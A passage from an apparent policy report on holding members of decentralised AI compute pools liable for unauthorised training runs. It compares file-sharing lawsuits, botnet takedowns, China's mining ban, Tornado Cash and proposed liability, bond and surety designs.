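BitTorrent splits a file into pieces, which users download from one another and pass on. The people sharing a particular file form a "swarm". Some copyright owners have tried to sue a whole swarm in one case, arguing that its members made the copies together.

AF Holdings, which claimed the copyright in a pornographic film, sued 1,058 unnamed people in one lawsuit. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *AF Holdings, LLC v. Does 1-1058* (2014) describes the approach of its lawyers, Prenda Law. They collected the internet addresses of people who had downloaded a film, sued them together to save on filing fees, and demanded the subscribers' names from their internet providers. Then they offered to settle, typically for $2,000 to $4,000 each, according to the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts' *AF Holdings v. Does* (2014). If everyone had paid, the case would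 have brought in between $2.1 million and $4.2 million. Even an innocent subscriber might have paid to avoid being publicly accused of downloading pornography.

The internet providers, including Comcast and Verizon, refused to supply the names. In 2014 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed with them because most of the 1,058 people probably lived elsewhere, so the trial court had no power over them. Judge David Tatel accepted an argument from EFF, a digital-rights group, that AF Holdings could have checked this with simple tools that estimate the location of an internet address.

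Tatel also rejected joining all the users in one case. JD Supra's *DC Circuit Limits Discovery and Joinder* explains that people in the same swarm at the same time might have taken part in the same series of transactions, but AF Holdings had combined downloads spread over nearly five months. Some other courts had been more willing to treat everyone who downloaded the same file as part of one series. The dispute was only about whether AF Holdings could sue the users together, and winning it would not have made each user liable for what the others copied.

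Members of a compute pool are more closely connected than most users of a swarm. Their machines merge results into one model, and all 1,000 holders in the imagined pool take part for the same 29 days. In a pool like Covenant-72B, whose contributors came and went, someone from the first week might never have overlapped with someone from the last. A judge could still treat the whole run as one series of transactions, because each round builds on the previous round's model.

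An internet address is also weak evidence against a person in file-sharing cases. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), the subscriber ran a care home where residents and visitors could also use the internet connection. A federal appeals court held that being the subscriber was not enough to make him liable. A university whose address appears in a pool's records could raise the same defence if many students used its network.

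Prenda's campaign produced millions of dollars in settlements before it collapsed, but BitTorrent continued to work as before. Two of Prenda's lawyers later pleaded guilty to fraud and admitted that they had uploaded some of the films themselves to catch people downloading them.

### Botnets

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. Like a pool, it can contain thousands of machines belonging to different people in different countries, but the owners usually don't know their machines are part of it.

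In April 2026, for example, American authorities repaired hijacked home routers without accusing their owners of anything. Russian military intelligence had taken over thousands of routers worldwide and used some of them to steal passwords and emails. With a court's permission, the FBI remotely repaired those in the United States, whose owners the Justice Department called "unsuspecting Americans." Infosecurity Magazine's *US Thwarts DNS Hijacking Network Controlled by Russian APT28 Hackers* reports that owners could undo the FBI's changes by resetting the router, and that internet providers would tell them what had happened. According to the Justice Department, the operation covered only the American part of the network, so foreign routers needed action elsewhere.

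Sality, a botnet with no central server that had been running since 2003, is the closest technical match to a pool with no coordinator. On 31 August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike, working with police, cut its operator off from the infected machines. Help Net Security's *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet’s 23-year run* (2026) describes the method. Each machine kept a list of other infected machines through which it received instructions, and checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online. CrowdStrike exploited this check to replace the listed machines with computers it controlled. Many infected machines were behind firewalls, so CrowdStrike had to wait for them to make contact. The authorities also seized the web domains from which the machines downloaded files.

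More than 15,000 machines were still infected with Sality, a botnet that had controlled up to a million at its peak (The Brussels Times, *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices*, 2026). Some reports give a figure of 11 million, but that counts internet addresses, and one machine can use many of those over the years. The Europol-backed operation broke the network without punishing anyone for running it, and officials did not name the operator (Kapko, *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, 2026).

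In November 2026, authorities removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers and seized the American domain names that criminals used to control it. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) links the malware to ransomware attacks that cost at least 44 American victims about $28.8 million. American and European authorities also broke up SocksEscort, a network that sold access to infected routers, and seized 34 domains, 23 servers and $3.5 million in cryptocurrency, according to Tom's Hardware's *DoJ dismantles botnet made of 360,000 infected routers and IOT devices* (2026).

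Botnet clean-ups don't always last. In an earlier case, the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Disrupts Botnet* warned owners that a router could be reinfected if they restarted it without fixing the underlying weakness. In March 2026, authorities seized equipment behind four botnets with a combined total of more than three million devices. But Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) reports that newer botnets had already copied the way one of the four spread.

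American police would have trouble using the same legal power against a compute pool. Since 2016, a federal rule has allowed a single judge to authorise remote access to computers in five or more districts if hackers have damaged them without permission, but holders who willingly installed the pool's software have not been hacked. The rule also covers computers whose location someone has hidden by technical means, which might apply to some secret pools. Even then, willing holders could reinstall the software or switch to a new version, which owners of routers infected by a botnet would not want to do.

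### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin miners compete for rewards by performing huge numbers of calculations on specialised computers. In May 2021 China's central government called for a crackdown on mining, and over the following weeks several provinces ordered mines to close. A national notice in September classed mining as an industry to be phased out and prohibited new projects.

The government relied on its power over industry and electricity, so it did not need to prove that miners had acted together. Officials inspected mining sites and ordered power companies to disconnect the sites. A mine that used cheap electricity from a hydroelectric dam had to shut down or move, regardless of who owned the machines.

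The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China had about 44 percent of the world's Bitcoin computing power in May 2021 and none in July or August. The estimate rose to 22 percent in September and was 21 percent in January 2022. Cambridge researchers doubted that miners could have rebuilt so much capacity in a month. They thought some had probably kept mining in secret, hiding their location at first and becoming less careful later.

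Their estimates rely on the locations that mining pools record for their members' internet addresses. Miners can disguise their locations, so neither the zero nor the later 22 percent is exact. It is clearer that many miners left China. The United States and Kazakhstan gained large shares of mining. Bitcoin's total computing power roughly halved in the weeks after the crackdown but recovered by the end of the year. The crackdown greatly reduced mining in China but had little lasting effect on the amount of mining worldwide.

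A similar approach would work less well against small holders of AI chips. Bitcoin mines often draw many megawatts at one site, whereas the power use of a single eight-chip server does not stand out from that of an ordinary business.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a "mixer". People deposit cryptocurrency into a shared fund and later withdraw the same amount to a different account, which makes the money hard to trace. Prosecutors say criminals used it to hide more than $1 billion, including hundreds of millions from a theft linked to North Korean hackers.

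In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The listing included the software's addresses on the Ethereum blockchain. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later found that use of the mixer dropped immediately but partly recovered.

Six users of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash challenged the US sanctions against it, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in their favour in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The law lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The mixer's main programs were "immutable", so nobody could change, delete or control them, or stop others from using them. The court held that these programs were not property because nobody could own them, so the Treasury could not block them. The decision did not protect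 programs that someone still controlled. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025, as Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet* reports.

Prosecutors also pursued Roman Storm, one of the mixer's founders. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and evade sanctions. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* (2026) reports that prosecutors asked for an October 2026 retrial on those two charges. In April 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla heard Storm's argument that the evidence against him was too weak, but did not rule that day. According to Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* (2026), one person at the hearing thought the judge was considering retrial dates late in the year.

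Storm says he only wrote open-source code and did not control what others did with it. Prosecutors replied that he had helped money launderers and profited from their use of the mixer. One prosecutor also implied that ordinary users might be liable if their money had mixed with criminals' money. That comes close to collective liability for the whole network, but the government has charged founders and developers, not everyone in the pool.

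The *Van Loon* decision would matter most for a compute pool that ran on unchangeable software and had no organiser. Even then, a government could ban people from joining the pool, since a holder's chips are property. A company like Pluralis Research, which can expel contributors and end the run, would struggle to claim that nobody was in control.

The table compares the results, with Sality representing the botnets.

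| Case | Target | Legal theory | Method | Measured result | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ooki DAO | Token holders as an association | Unregistered trading | Default judgment and website removal | $643,542 penalty, payment unclear; $250,000 from founders | Software on the blockchain |
| *Sarcuni* and *Lido* | Founders, investors and other token holders | Partnership | Private lawsuits | Claims could continue; no award in either ruling | Both groups' software |
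| AF Holdings | 1,058 internet subscribers | Copying in one swarm | Joint lawsuit and demands for names | Court blocked the demand for names | BitTorrent |
| Sality | Operator's network | Computer crime | Domain seizures and false list entries | Operator lost more than 15,000 machines | Unnamed operator |
| Chinese mining | Mining businesses | Industrial policy | Closures and power cuts | Estimated share fell from 44 percent to zero, then returned to about 21 percent | Hidden mines and mining abroad |
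| Tornado Cash | Software and a founder | Sanctions and criminal conspiracy | Sanctions listing and prosecution | Use fell; sanctions lifted; one conviction | Unchangeable programs |

### Jurisdiction and serving papers

An American court can usually decide a claim against a foreign defendant only if the defendant has some connection with the place where the court sits. The CFTC had an easier task in *Ooki* because federal commodities law let Judge Orrick count the DAO's contacts with the whole country. The CFTC alleged that the DAO had offered its software to Americans, that some token holders had voted while in the United States, and that its founders had promoted it there. Orrick found these contacts more than enough to give the court jurisdiction.

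That decision concerned the DAO as a group, so it does not settle whether an American court could order an individual foreign member to pay. Suppose a German firm lends eight chips to a pool run from San Francisco. A claimant would argue that the firm sent work to an American company every half hour for a month. The firm could reply that it worked entirely in Germany and that the coordinator's location was irrelevant to it. Its defence might be weaker if it had signed a contract naming California's courts.

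Serving papers abroad is also difficult. Many countries belong to the Hague Service Convention, under which each country has an authority that receives foreign court papers and delivers them locally. But the convention does not apply if nobody knows the defendant's address. If a pool's members use pseudonyms, a judge might allow service through its chat channel, as Orrick did. This would probably be enough to notify an organised group, but it is less convincing as notice to someone who disconnected his machine a year earlier and no longer reads the messages.

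### Collecting money and evidence abroad

A claimant who wins may need a foreign court to enforce the judgment in the country where the holder keeps property. Courts often refuse if the defendant did not receive proper notice, so serving papers through a chat box could put enforcement at risk. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 makes civil judgments easier to enforce among the countries that have joined it. The United States has signed the convention but had not ratified it by the end of 2025.

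Fines are harder to collect abroad than compensation. Courts traditionally refuse to enforce another country's taxes and penalties, and most American states' laws on recognising foreign judgments exclude fines. The $6,000 charge for joining an unregistered run would probably be treated as a penalty, so a government might collect it from local holders but receive nothing from foreign ones. Someone claiming $10 million in damages would have a better chance, especially under joint and several liability, which would allow them to pursue a wealthy holder in a cooperative country for the full amount. That holder would struggle to recover $10,000 each from hundreds of others abroad, because the legal costs of each claim could exceed that sum.

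Police face similar obstacles when they need evidence from abroad. Under mutual legal assistance treaties, one country asks another to obtain records or question witnesses in a criminal case. A review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests, and that some took much longer. The imagined training run would be over in 29 days. Many countries also use their strongest powers to help only if the conduct is a crime under their own law. These countries treat hacking as a crime, but few have any law against training a model without permission.

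Cooperation was slow even in the Sality case, where governments agreed that the botnet was criminal. Europol, the EU's police agency, had worked on it since 2017, and the partners held weekly calls in the final weeks. The operation depended on simultaneous action in several countries. A pool's members could defeat a similar effort if even one well-connected country let them continue.

### The EU's representative requirement

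The EU's AI Act partly solves the problem of finding a foreign organisation. Before a provider outside the EU puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, it must appoint a representative there in writing. The representative must check that the provider has prepared the required documents, keep copies for ten years and give authorities information on request. Authorities can contact the representative instead of the provider. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the Commission's AI Office.

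A representative would have helped the CFTC in *Ooki* by providing a real address and a person who has to answer. It would do less to help the Commission collect a fine, because the Act's fines for general-purpose models apply to the provider and do not make the representative pay on its behalf. The EU's Product Liability Directive, by contrast, can make an authorised representative pay victims when a product's manufacturer is outside the EU. A representative would probably charge more to accept that risk, or refuse to work for a pool with no money.

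Open-source models are exempt from the requirement to appoint an EU representative unless they pose systemic risk. An openly licensed model the size of Covenant-72B would therefore not need a representative. The imagined pool's model would need one because its training run used more than 10^25 operations. The duty falls on the model's provider, so individual foreign holders of compute would not need their own representatives.

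The requirement also depends on the provider's cooperation. A coordinator that wants European customers has a reason to appoint someone, but a pool that releases its model anonymously does not. Even a well-known company may ignore European regulators. France's data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, €20 million in 2022, then imposed another €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with the authority's order.

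### Did enforcement reach the members?

Enforcement mostly reached organisers, or companies that a network depended on. The CFTC obtained money from Ooki's founders and an order against the DAO's website. *Lido* reached further into the membership, but Samuels chose to sue large investors whose names and plans were public. The botnet takedowns relied on domain registrars and internet providers, while Chinese officials cut off Bitcoin miners' electricity without needing to decide who was responsible for the network.

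AF Holdings and its lawyers came closest to collecting from ordinary members, through settlements in their wider campaign. They still needed internet providers to identify people, and they made money because many subscribers found it cheaper to settle than to fight. This is a poor precedent for compute pools, because a system that earns money by accusing hundreds of people at once can make innocent people pay as easily as guilty ones.

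Authorities need fewer resources to act against organisers and suppliers than to pursue a thousand holders, and they can often do so without deciding how much each member contributed. Proposals to place duties on companies that rent out compute rely on the same reasoning. But a pool whose members own their chips may not need a cloud provider or a public website, beyond somewhere to exchange updates.

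Delay also matters more with a training run, because it produces a model that members can keep. Cutting off a botnet's operator or closing a trading website can prevent later harm even after years of delay. The CFTC obtained its judgment against Ooki about nine months after suing, and by then the imagined pool would have had its finished model for eight months.

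## Which liability rules would suit a pool of small compute holders?

No published proposal appears to make small compute holders liable for one another. The closest proposals concern large AI companies, cloud providers and the people who write decentralised software. Kryś and colleagues warn that decentralised training may have "no obvious point of accountability or intervention", but their recommended next steps are mostly technical and include no liability rule for contributors.

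Legislators could still build such a rule from existing ideas. Two of the six designs in the table adapt published proposals. The other four are inferences from medieval sureties, hazardous waste law, blockchain deposits and export controls.

| Design | Basis | Trigger | Who pays | Defence | Information needed | Likely way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator answers for the pool | Published, for large developers | Harm, or a run that breaks the rules | Coordinator | Did not direct the run | Who directed the run and how large it was | Coordinator has no money, or there is none |
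| Registration, responsible person and bond | Inference | Breach by a registered pool | The bond, then the responsible person | Pool followed the rules | Planned compute and a name | Pool never registers |
| Members stand surety | Inference | Another member fails to pay | Every member | Never joined, or reported the breach in time | Full list of members | Wealthy members leave or pay for everyone |
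| Payment by share, with an exemption | Inference | Breach by the pool | Each holder above the exemption | Contribution was very small | Each holder's compute | Exemption covers the whole pool |
| Liability for ignoring warnings | Inference | Staying connected after a clear warning | Holders who knew | Had no warning, or left promptly | Messages and notices | Holders avoid finding out |
| Intermediaries refuse unregistered pools | Published, for cloud firms and decentralised platforms | Serving an unregistered pool | Intermediary | Checked the register | Customer's identity and the run's registration | Members need no intermediary |

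### The coordinator answers for the pool

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, published a model bill for American states. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes, meaning they would have to pay even if they had been careful. It defines a developer as anyone who "conducted or directed" a run of more than 10^26 operations in aggregate and also develops, maintains or controls the model. The word "aggregate" avoids California's difficulty over how much compute a person "has used". A coordinator who directed the enlarged pool of 10,000 holders could count as a developer regardless of who owned the chips, but the original 1,000 holders' run would be too small.

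Holders who only lent machines would owe nothing under this bill. It exempts those who supply compute, networks or software libraries but do not direct or materially shape the model's development. Universities are also exempt unless they are the developer.

The harm must also include at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. Civil penalties are separate from compensation, and the bill caps them at $5 million per violation unless the harm involves critical infrastructure.

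A second bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), covers smaller losses from defective models. Developers, distributors and deployers would be jointly and severally liable, with contribution in proportion to their part in causing the harm. Courts would consider how much each defendant could have known about the model's risks, which would usually shift the cost towards a coordinator. The bill counts an unincorporated association as a person, so a court might treat a pool with no organiser as the developer, but the court would still have to decide which members owed the money.

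This bill also discourages coordinators from destroying evidence. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for at least six years after release. If a developer failed to produce these records, a court could assume that they would have damaged its case.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), by the insurance researcher Cristian Trout, proposes concentrating liability even further. After a critical AI accident, victims could sue only the developer. Its liability would be capped well above what it could pay from its own assets, and the law would require it to carry insurance. A single defendant reduces legal costs and keeps premiums down. Compulsory insurance would be essential for a compute pool, because without it victims could sue a coordinator with perhaps $4 million but could not claim the holders' $250 million of hardware.

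### Registration and a bond

A bond requirement would make the pool register, name a responsible person within reach of the courts and deposit money before the run starts. The authorities could take the money if the pool broke the rules, and registration would also let them examine the run in advance. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that suing after the event is an inadequate way to govern advanced AI and in some respects makes matters worse, so governments or neutral experts need the power to investigate risks beforehand.

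Some blockchain systems already use deposits in a similar way. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a scheme whose users deposit collateral to guarantee that they will submit the correct output of an AI model. Software can check whether an output is correct, but deciding whether a pool has neglected its safety duties is much harder to automate, so a regulator or court would need to control the deposit.

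For a bond of $10 million, each of the 1,000 holders would deposit $10,000, or 4 percent of the value of his hardware. If he could otherwise earn 5 percent a year on that money, locking it up for a year would cost him $500. He could accept this if taking part were worth $5,000 to him, as in the earlier examples. But a model may cause harm long after training ends. Tsalidis's catastrophe bill makes developers who release a model's parameters liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Locking up the deposit for that long would cost the holder about $2,800. A bond is therefore better suited to penalties for breaking rules during the run than to compensation for later harm.

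Insurance would tie up less money. With a 1 percent chance of a $10 million loss, the average loss is $100,000, or $100 per holder before the insurer's costs and profit. However, insurers have little loss data for estimating that 1 percent. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a federal database of AI incidents to supply the missing data. The think tank also wants Congress to prepare a layered scheme like the nuclear industry's and introduce it in stages.

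Insurers would also have to counter moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that insurance would reduce harm from AI most if one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, covered a few major developers against catastrophes. He doubts that such an insurer would form without a government mandate. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the research. His argument supports insuring the coordinator, since an insurer could inspect one company but hardly 1,000 holders for $100 each.

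Registration could give the pool its own legal identity. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests company law as a model for groups of AI agents, because it can make the firm liable instead of individual employees. A pool with a legal identity but no assets would mostly protect its members from claims, so the bond matters more than the legal form.

### Members as sureties, and a proposal for AI companies

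In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes something like mutual surety for large AI companies. Friedman notes that no company could pay for the worst accidents it might cause. The company therefore has too little reason to prevent losses beyond what it can pay, and its victims go without full compensation. Companies also fear that careless competitors will overtake them if they spend more on safety.

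Friedman would make the company that caused a catastrophe pay first. If the damages exceeded what it could pay, all the other frontier companies would cover the rest in proportion to how risky each was. A formula could estimate riskiness from compute, model size and AI revenue. He bases this scheme on the guaranty associations through which American insurers cover claims against a failed competitor.

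Suppose a company causes $100 billion of damage and can pay only $40 billion. Its four competitors owe the remaining $60 billion, and the formula assigns them 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The safest competitor has the 10 percent share and pays $6 billion. If such a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, that company's average cost is $60 million a year, so it has good reason to watch its competitors closely.

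The companies might agree on safety practices and outside audits, or share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models. A company that develops such a tool now pays the full cost, while competitors can copy it and receive much of the benefit. Under Friedman's scheme the developer would gain from giving the tool away, because every accident it prevented at another company would reduce the developer's own expected bill. He suggests an exemption from competition law to ensure these agreements are legal.

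Companies could also form a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done. It could offer basic cover to companies that met minimum standards and more cover to those that exceeded them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also argues that residual liability would encourage the industry to police itself. It adds that AI companies already share a reputation, since a disaster at one would hurt them all.

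One objection is moral hazard, since a company may take more risks if its competitors will pay for part of the damage. Friedman's main reply is that the company must use up its own money first, so other companies' contributions don't save it from ruin. The formula also gives safer companies a smaller share of other companies' losses. He adds that limited assets already create moral hazard, because victims bear the losses a company can't pay. If competitors covered those losses instead, they would have more reason to restrain a reckless company.

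He acknowledges a drawback to his main reply. A bankrupt company might have been close to an important safety discovery, or a less careful competitor might buy its assets and hire its staff. Legislators could therefore make the others pay earlier, for example once the damage reaches a fixed amount. To discourage recklessness, the law could treat their contributions as loans that the company must repay, and deny it government grants.

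These replies are reasonable for a handful of companies that know one another and expect to stay in business, but they work much less well for a compute pool. If a pool owed $10 million and its coordinator could pay only $4 million, each of 1,000 holders would owe $6,000 of the rest. If the chance of this were 1 percent, each holder's expected cost would be $60, or about 6 cents for each of the 999 others he might watch. He would also have little to watch, because a formula based on compute and model size would rate holders with identical servers in the same pool as equally risky, however careful each of them was.

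Friedman notes that his scheme depends on courts regularly holding the first company liable. A pool with no coordinator may have no equivalent of that first company, which would leave it unclear when the others should begin to pay. The scheme could work better between pools. If ten coordinators guaranteed each other's debts, the same $6 million would cost each of the other nine about $667,000. At a 1 percent chance, each would pay nearly $7,000 on average. That is probably enough to make them read each other's safety reports, but it would not pay for a serious audit.

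### Payment by share, with an exemption

If each holder were liable only in proportion to his share of the compute, he would not have to pay strangers' shares of the damages. Exempting very small contributors would resemble the settlements in hazardous waste law, and it would spare the same small organisations that Pistillo and colleagues want compute thresholds to protect.

An exemption for small contributors is difficult to set because a large pool may consist entirely of them. Suppose the law exempts anyone who supplied less than 0.2 percent of a run. In a pool of 1,000 equal contributors, each supplies 0.1 percent, so nobody would pay. If the same holders formed four pools of 250, each would supply 0.4 percent of a run and all would have to pay. A percentage threshold would therefore encourage larger pools.

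Exempting a fixed amount of compute would avoid that problem. If the law exempted each holder's first 10^21 operations, someone with eight H100s could take part for about a day and a half without owing anything. After 29 days he would have contributed 20 times the exempt amount. A person with one gaming card would remain exempt for more than a month. The authorities would need reliable records of each contribution and a way to stop people from claiming the exemption repeatedly under different names.

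### Liability for ignoring a warning

Another way to protect ordinary contributors is to hold liable only those who knew that a run was illegal or ignored clear signs. Regulators could make knowledge easier to prove by publishing a warning about the run and asking the pool to display it in its software. Holders who disconnected within two days of the warning would owe nothing.

Suppose the regulator issued the warning on the tenth day of the imagined run and everyone left by the twelfth. The total would stop at about 8×10^24 operations, below the European threshold of 10^25. It would still end below the threshold if fewer than about 150 of the 1,000 holders stayed for the remaining 17 days. Unlike a fine on everyone who enrolled, this rule would let each holder protect himself by leaving.

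The warning would have to reach people who rarely look at the software, and organisers might remove it. Some hardware also makes it easier for holders to claim ignorance. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes systems that seal off a computation so that even the machine's administrator cannot observe it. A holder using one could truthfully say he did not know what his chips were doing. If that excused him, organisers would have a reason to use sealed systems in every pool. Legislators could address this with a presumption of knowledge, like the one in the American export rule, for holders who connected without checking a public register.

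### Intermediaries refuse unregistered pools

Marketplaces, cloud companies and software maintainers could stop some illegal runs before they start. Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to check customers' identities and cut off those who lack a required licence. They compare this with airlines, which check passengers' identities and must sometimes refuse to let them board. An intermediary would have to ask for proof of registration before supplying machines or services to a pool's joint run. It would pay a penalty if it skipped the check, but not if the customer had deceived it convincingly.

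Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* objects that if customer checks begin at a set amount of compute per facility, evaders will know exactly how to split a run to avoid them, perhaps into as few as three or four pieces. A duty to check every joint run, however small each customer's part, would close this gap. But companies would have to ask all customers whether they were joining a pool, and some would lie.

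Marketplaces such as Akash and io.net let anyone rent out graphics processors, and software matches owners to customers. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) suggests limiting what anonymous, unregistered users can do on decentralised platforms. It also calls for research into who uses these platforms and why, since users may be producing video game graphics or running climate simulations. That research should come first, because identity checks would be a considerable burden if few users were training AI.

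Hu and Rong go further and would regulate the people who build the underlying software. They point out that sometimes nobody can identify a responsible person, and sometimes the person identified can no longer stop the system. Alexey Pertsev, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, received a prison sentence of more than five years, yet the mixer continued to operate. Software can instead make some actions impossible. For example, a pool's program could block any large run that lacks a certificate from the register.

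Hu and Rong recognise that this could give engineers unaccountable power, so they insist that the rules be transparent, legitimate and open to challenge. There is also a practical difficulty, because members can copy an open-source program and remove the check.

Published proposals disagree about how much responsibility intermediaries should bear. Tsalidis's catastrophe bill exempts those who do not direct or materially shape a model's development, while Heim and colleagues would give cloud companies substantial duties. Ansari cites Mueller, who argues that governing compute as a general capability would require total control of distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. Regulators would need less control than that to impose duties on companies that knowingly host joint runs. Heim and colleagues accept that training could move to countries with weaker rules unless many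 governments act together.

### A $10 million penalty under each design

Suppose the pool trains a model using more than 10^25 operations without permission, and the authorities impose a $10 million penalty. Each holder can pay at most $250,000, the value of their hardware.

In the first version, the coordinator has $4 million and a complete list of the 1,000 holders, but 400 of them have vanished. The coordinator's messages prove that 30 of the remaining holders knew the run was illegal. A solvent company hosted the exchange of updates without checking the register. In the second version, there is no coordinator, host or list. Investigators identify only 100 holders and can prove that five of them knew.

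For the bond design, we assume that the pool with a coordinator registered a smaller run, collected $10,000 from every member and then exceeded the limit, while the pool without a coordinator never registered. For payment by share, we assume that the exemption is low enough for everyone to owe money. In the fifth design, the coordinator pays what it can and the holders who knew share the rest.

| Design | Collected with a coordinator | Collected without one |
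|---|---|---|
| Coordinator answers | $4 million from the coordinator | Nothing |
| Registration and bond | $10 million, at $10,000 per holder | Nothing |
| Members stand surety | $10 million, at about $16,700 from each of 600 holders | $10 million, at $100,000 from each of 100 holders |
| Payment by share | $6 million, at $10,000 from each of 600 holders | $1 million, at $10,000 from each of 100 holders |
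| Liability for ignoring warnings | $10 million: $4 million from the coordinator and $200,000 from each of 30 holders | $1.25 million, at $250,000 from each of five holders |
| Intermediaries refuse | $10 million from the hosting company | Nothing |

The bond looks best for the pool with a coordinator. It raises the whole amount without charging the remaining members for the 400 who vanished, because those 400 paid their deposits before they left. The hosting company could also pay in full, but a company facing a $10 million penalty would probably check the register and refuse the run. Refusing would raise no money, but it would prevent the violation, which is better than collecting a penalty.

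The bond has the same weakness as other penalties based on a pool's total, since a holder can lose his deposit however careful he is. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring the coordinator to supply the first $2 million, which would lower each holder's deposit to $8,000. They could also return the deposit to anyone who left promptly after a warning. The coordinator would then have a strong reason to stay within the limit, and each holder would have a reason to leave if it did not.

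A pool without a coordinator could comply by choosing a responsible person and collecting a bond. That person would need enough authority to report on the training and deal with regulators, but would not have to direct it. If marketplaces and cloud companies refused unregistered pools, members would have a reason to register. Members who owned their machines and exchanged updates directly would not need those companies, so they could ignore both rules.

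Only mutual surety raises the full $10 million from such a pool, by charging the 100 identified holders ten times their share. Under payment by share, each of them pays only their own share, which raises a tenth of the penalty. The $6,000 charge for joining an unregistered run would raise $600,000 from the same people.

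## When is group liability unfair, unlawful or useless?

Under mutual surety, the 100 holders identified by investigators would pay for 900 strangers. Some philosophers think nobody can be to blame for what a stranger did. Others think the members of a group can be to blame under certain conditions, but few pools meet them. Courts set separate limits, and a rule that respects both the moral and legal limits may still achieve little if the holders have no money.

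### Can one person answer for another?

H. D. Lewis (1948), in *Collective Responsibility*, was especially certain that nobody can be morally responsible for someone else's conduct. He was writing just after the Second World War, partly about German war guilt, and he wanted to ask what an average citizen could have done rather than blame a nation. If guilt could spread, one person's choice would make another person morally worse, which Lewis found absurd.

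Lewis gives the example of a burglary in which a habitual thief breaks in with a reluctant novice, after an acquaintance with a grudge against the owner has told them about the house. Someone else covers their escape, and a dealer sells the goods. Lewis counts several crimes, each as bad as that person's own part, rather than one crime for which all five share the blame. The acquaintance may be the worst of them, even if he faces no legal penalty. By the same reasoning, a holder who lent one server but urged everyone to ignore the permit rules could be guiltier than a firm that lent 400 chips.

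Lewis still accepts group penalties as a practical device. A teacher who cannot find the culprits may punish the whole class, which might deter the culprits or persuade their classmates to deal with them. He thinks teachers should do this as little as possible because it leaves a sense of injustice. He also thinks it does not make the innocent pupils guilty, so he could accept a law that made holders compensate a victim, provided nobody treated the payment as proof of wrongdoing.

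Blame is also harder to divide than damages. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes Michael Zimmerman's example of several people who push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle. Zimmerman holds each willing participant fully responsible, whereas dividing blame by contribution would make each pusher less guilty whenever another joined. On his view, a thousand holders who knowingly trained a dangerous model would each be fully to blame, although a court might still divide the damages equally among them.

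### Feinberg's conditions

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg was more willing to defend group liability. His 1968 paper, republished in Russian as *Коллективная ответственность* (Feinberg, 2025), begins with the ordinary case, in which a person's act helped to cause the harm, the person was at fault, and the fault itself led to the harm. A holder who gave a false address when he joined a pool was at fault but does not meet the third requirement, because the lie did not make the model dangerous. The law sometimes drops these requirements, for example when a surety company pays for an employee who has stolen from his employer and fled. Feinberg thinks such arrangements can transfer the duty to pay but never the guilt. Hannah Arendt agreed in her reply, *Collective Responsibility* (1987).

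He distinguishes four situations:

- One member is at fault and the whole group pays, as under frankpledge.
- Many people share a fault but only one causes harm. Several guests drive home drunk from a party, and one of them hits a pedestrian.
- Everyone's fault contributes. A thousand strong swimmers on a beach ignore a drowning man.
- The group is at fault but no individual is. A lone gunman robs a train full of passengers who could have overpowered him together, though nobody could fairly expect any one of them to go first.

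The beach has as many people as the imagined pool has holders, but any one of the swimmers could have saved the man. Keeping the run below 10^25 FLOP would require about half the holders to leave. The holders are therefore more like the passengers, although unplugging a server takes much less courage than rushing a gunman.

Feinberg thinks it is justified to hold blameless members liable only in a group with solidarity, meaning shared interests, mutual attachment and a common fate. Members must also know the rule in advance and have some control over the people they answer for. For criminal penalties, he adds the condition that effective professional policing is impossible. He thinks frankpledge met these conditions and worked, a more favourable judgment than Maitland's. But he thinks it could not work among people who move often and barely know their neighbours.

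Feinberg also notes that when societies gave up mutual surety, professional police took over the job of watching people, and everyone lost privacy as police technology improved. Chip registries and on-chip meters involve the same trade-off, because a regulator that cannot rely on holders to monitor each other has to monitor them itself.

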